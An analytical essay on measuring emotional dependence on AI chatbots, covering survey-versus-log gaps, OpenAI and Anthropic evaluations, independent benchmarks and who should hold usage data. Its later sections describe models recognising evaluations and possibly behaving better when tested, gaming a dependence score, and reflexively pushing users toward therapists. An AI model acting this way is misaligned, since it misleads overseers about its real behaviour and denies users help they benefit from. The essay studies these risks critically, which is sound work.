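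The researchers also followed power users over time. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the signs mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something in these people's lives had caused the increase.

### What people do and what they report

Conversation logs can reveal emotional use that people leave out of surveys, but the gap between the two is easy to exaggerate. Lin and Hou (2026) write in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* that students underestimate their emotional engagement with AI. They cite a study in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their logs, while only 11.8% acknowledged using AI for companionship.

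Neither figure is about students. Both come from the survey of adult Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, which measured companionship in three ways:

| Result | Who it describes | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | All 1,131 people surveyed | They chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots |
| 51.0% | All 1,131 people surveyed | They described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" |
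| 92.9% | The 237 people who shared their chats | At least one conversation counted as companionship |

Someone who uses Character.AI mainly for adventure stories and once played a tender scene could be among the 92.9% without having underestimated their companionship use. The people who shared their chats may also differ from those who kept them private. A fair comparison would require asking those 237 people whether they had ever had a companionship conversation, then checking their answers against their logs.

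The paper's percentages are also hard to reconcile. It reports that 47.8% of people who did not name companionship as their main use had at least one such conversation. For the overall figure to be 92.9%, at least 86% of the people who shared chats would need to have named companionship as their main use, compared with 11.8% of everyone surveyed. One of the percentages probably has a different denominator from the one stated.

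The study still gives good reason not to rely on one survey question. Among people who said they used chatbots mainly for entertainment, about 53% described the relationship in terms such as "friend" or "emotional support". A company that asked only for people's main reason for using its chatbot would miss most of this. If it counted everyone who had ever had an affectionate conversation, it would include nearly all its users.

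### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's 2026 study of disempowerment, covers a broader kind of harm. It used automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, to look for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their values with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, some users asked Claude to write entire personal messages about a relationship and appeared to send them word for word.

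Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. It was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and it increased over the period studied. The researchers measured potential because they generally couldn't see what people did after closing the chat. The rate can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, which counts users instead of conversations and concerns attachment.

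### Testing the model's replies

A company has more control over its model's replies than over its users' feelings, and it can test the replies before release. OpenAI built a test from more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, and used language models to grade the replies. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model complied with company policy in 50.7% of cases and the October version in 97.6%.

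OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting score is weak evidence of how those models behave in ordinary conversations. Choosing such cases also made some improvement likely, because there was little room to do worse. Still, an improvement this large is good evidence that the model had learned to follow the policy.

Other comparisons found smaller improvements:

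| Comparison | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|
| Difficult test conversations, graded by language models | About 95% |
| Recent ChatGPT conversations | About 80% |
| Difficult conversations, judged by clinicians | 42% |

These figures are not strictly comparable, partly because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. But the 42% is a useful check on the 95% because the clinicians judged the replies for themselves.

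Clinicians also disagreed about which replies were good. Across the tests on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since two clinicians who each rejected 30% of replies at random would agree on 58% (0.3² + 0.7²). A compliance score of 97% therefore doesn't mean that 97% of clinicians would approve of a reply, or that any one clinician would approve of 97% of replies.

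### Results from 2026

OpenAI now runs tests in which a simulated user talks to the model at length and tries to draw out bad replies. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety) from August, gives these results for emotional reliance:

| Model | Simulated conversations | Separate test for under-18s |
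|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 92.7% |

The share of messages that broke the policy in simulated conversations rose from 1.1% with the June update to 3.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If replies were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in a 20-reply conversation would rise from about 20% to 55%. Bad replies probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures lower. OpenAI considered the two models largely comparable on this test, and it saw no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance when it tried the new model with real users. The simulated conversations are deliberately hard, so the live result is more relevant to the average user.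 The simulations may matter more for the few people who have long, intense conversations.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both the simulated conversations and the test for under-18s, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Under the policy behind these tests, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. The policy also rules out romantic role-play for under-18s.

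A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does with real users. In simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only coding, but a model might recognise a simulated lonely user just as easily.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes another method, which uses real conversations. The company took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the result. It predicted that replies breaking its mental health policy would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. This method reflects ordinary use more realistically than a set of hard cases does, though OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

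Replacing only the last reply also can't show how dependence develops. If a new model is slightly warmer in every message, a user might confide in it more each week and write things he would never have written to the old one. Those conversations don't exist yet, so the company can't replay them. A long randomised trial, like the one proposed earlier for companion apps, could detect the change.

### Independent tests

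Outside researchers can test a model's replies without access to users' conversations. For *INTIMA* (2025), Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite wrote 368 prompts based on psychological theory and users' accounts of AI companionship. They graded whether each reply reinforced companionship, maintained boundaries or did neither. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in all four models.

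*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) covers cognitive dependence as well. Its measures include whether an assistant encourages people to learn, leaves important decisions to them and maintains social boundaries. The assistants tested gave low to moderate support for users' agency overall, with large differences between developers. Both benchmarks are more than a year old, so their rankings don't describe current models.

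These tests require a judgement about which replies are good. A warm answer to a grieving man might reinforce companionship and also be what he needs. *INTIMA* can show that one model is warmer than another, but finding out which one leaves people better off would require a study of users.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), an independent study, evaluates companion chatbots on several platforms in crisis situations, which are more urgent than dependence. A chatbot could respond perfectly to a suicidal user and still routinely discourage people from seeing their friends, so crisis safety and dependence need separate tests.

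### When a company optimises its own score

OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to train its models and to track their performance. Training on the taxonomies is a sensible way to teach a model the policy, but it makes the model's score a less reliable sign of whether users are better off. Economists use the term Goodhart's law for this tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

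Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he would rather talk to it than to real people. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, the model thanks him, says it is there to add to what people give him, and asks what makes talking to it easier. He might find this helpful and call a friend. He might also feel lectured, and keep talking to it every night without mentioning his friends again. The reply would count as compliant in both cases, and the classifier would find fewer signs of attachment in his messages even if his life hadn't changed.

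The score could also improve because the company narrowed its definition of attachment. OpenAI says that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones as its tools develop. Whenever it changes the definition, it could run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations and publish both results.

A company can make its tests harder to game. For some of its security tests, OpenAI generates half the prompts with an attacking model that it didn't use in training. It could do the same with simulated lonely users, so that a model couldn't score well just by repeating phrases it had learned for the simulated users in its training. It would still need a randomised trial to find out whether the replies help users.

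A model could get a perfect score on a dependence test by answering every friendly message with advice to see a therapist, which would be useless to a housebound woman who enjoys discussing novels with it. OpenAI already measures how often its models refuse harmless requests. Companies could similarly measure how often their models push away people who benefit from using them.

Pressure in the other direction may be stronger. In Anthropic's study, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. A company that trained its model on those ratings would reward the behaviour that its safety tests penalise. An outsider who saw only the safety score would not know how the company had weighed user ratings against safety.

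### Who should have the data

Companies know more about personal use than they publish. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report based on an internal document, which became public only because an OpenAI employee shared it. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations sought life advice, and nearly half of those concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice could inflame emotions.

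Publishing the conversations would be far worse than keeping them secret. In the chats that Character.AI users donated, people discussed childhood trauma and suicidal thoughts. Even without the conversations, a list of emotionally dependent users is sensitive because it identifies the customers least likely to leave if the price goes up. A company that keeps such a list for safety should not share it with the staff who set prices and design promotions.

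Different groups need different data:

- Users should be able to see their own patterns, such as how often they talk to a chatbot after midnight. The company shouldn't tell them that they are dependent on the strength of a classifier that may be wrong four times in five.
- Regulators need totals, definitions and error rates, including separate figures for the heaviest users. They rarely need to read anyone's conversations.
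- Independent researchers need to link conversation labels to surveys and later outcomes, with users' consent, and to publish the results without the company's approval.

Researchers most need access to data beyond the conversations, because conversations alone cannot show whether a classifier detects dependence. Phang and colleagues have shown that much of this is practical. They analysed conversations without reading them, linked the classifier's labels to survey answers, and published the classifier prompts for others to use. An independent team could go further by inviting a random sample of flagged and unflagged users to an interview, and later asking those who had stopped using the chatbot how they were coping.

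Data donation lets researchers study chats without a company's help, but only 237 of the 1,131 people in the Character.AI survey shared theirs. People with the most intimate conversations may be the least willing to share them, and they are the people researchers most need to include in a study of emotional dependence.
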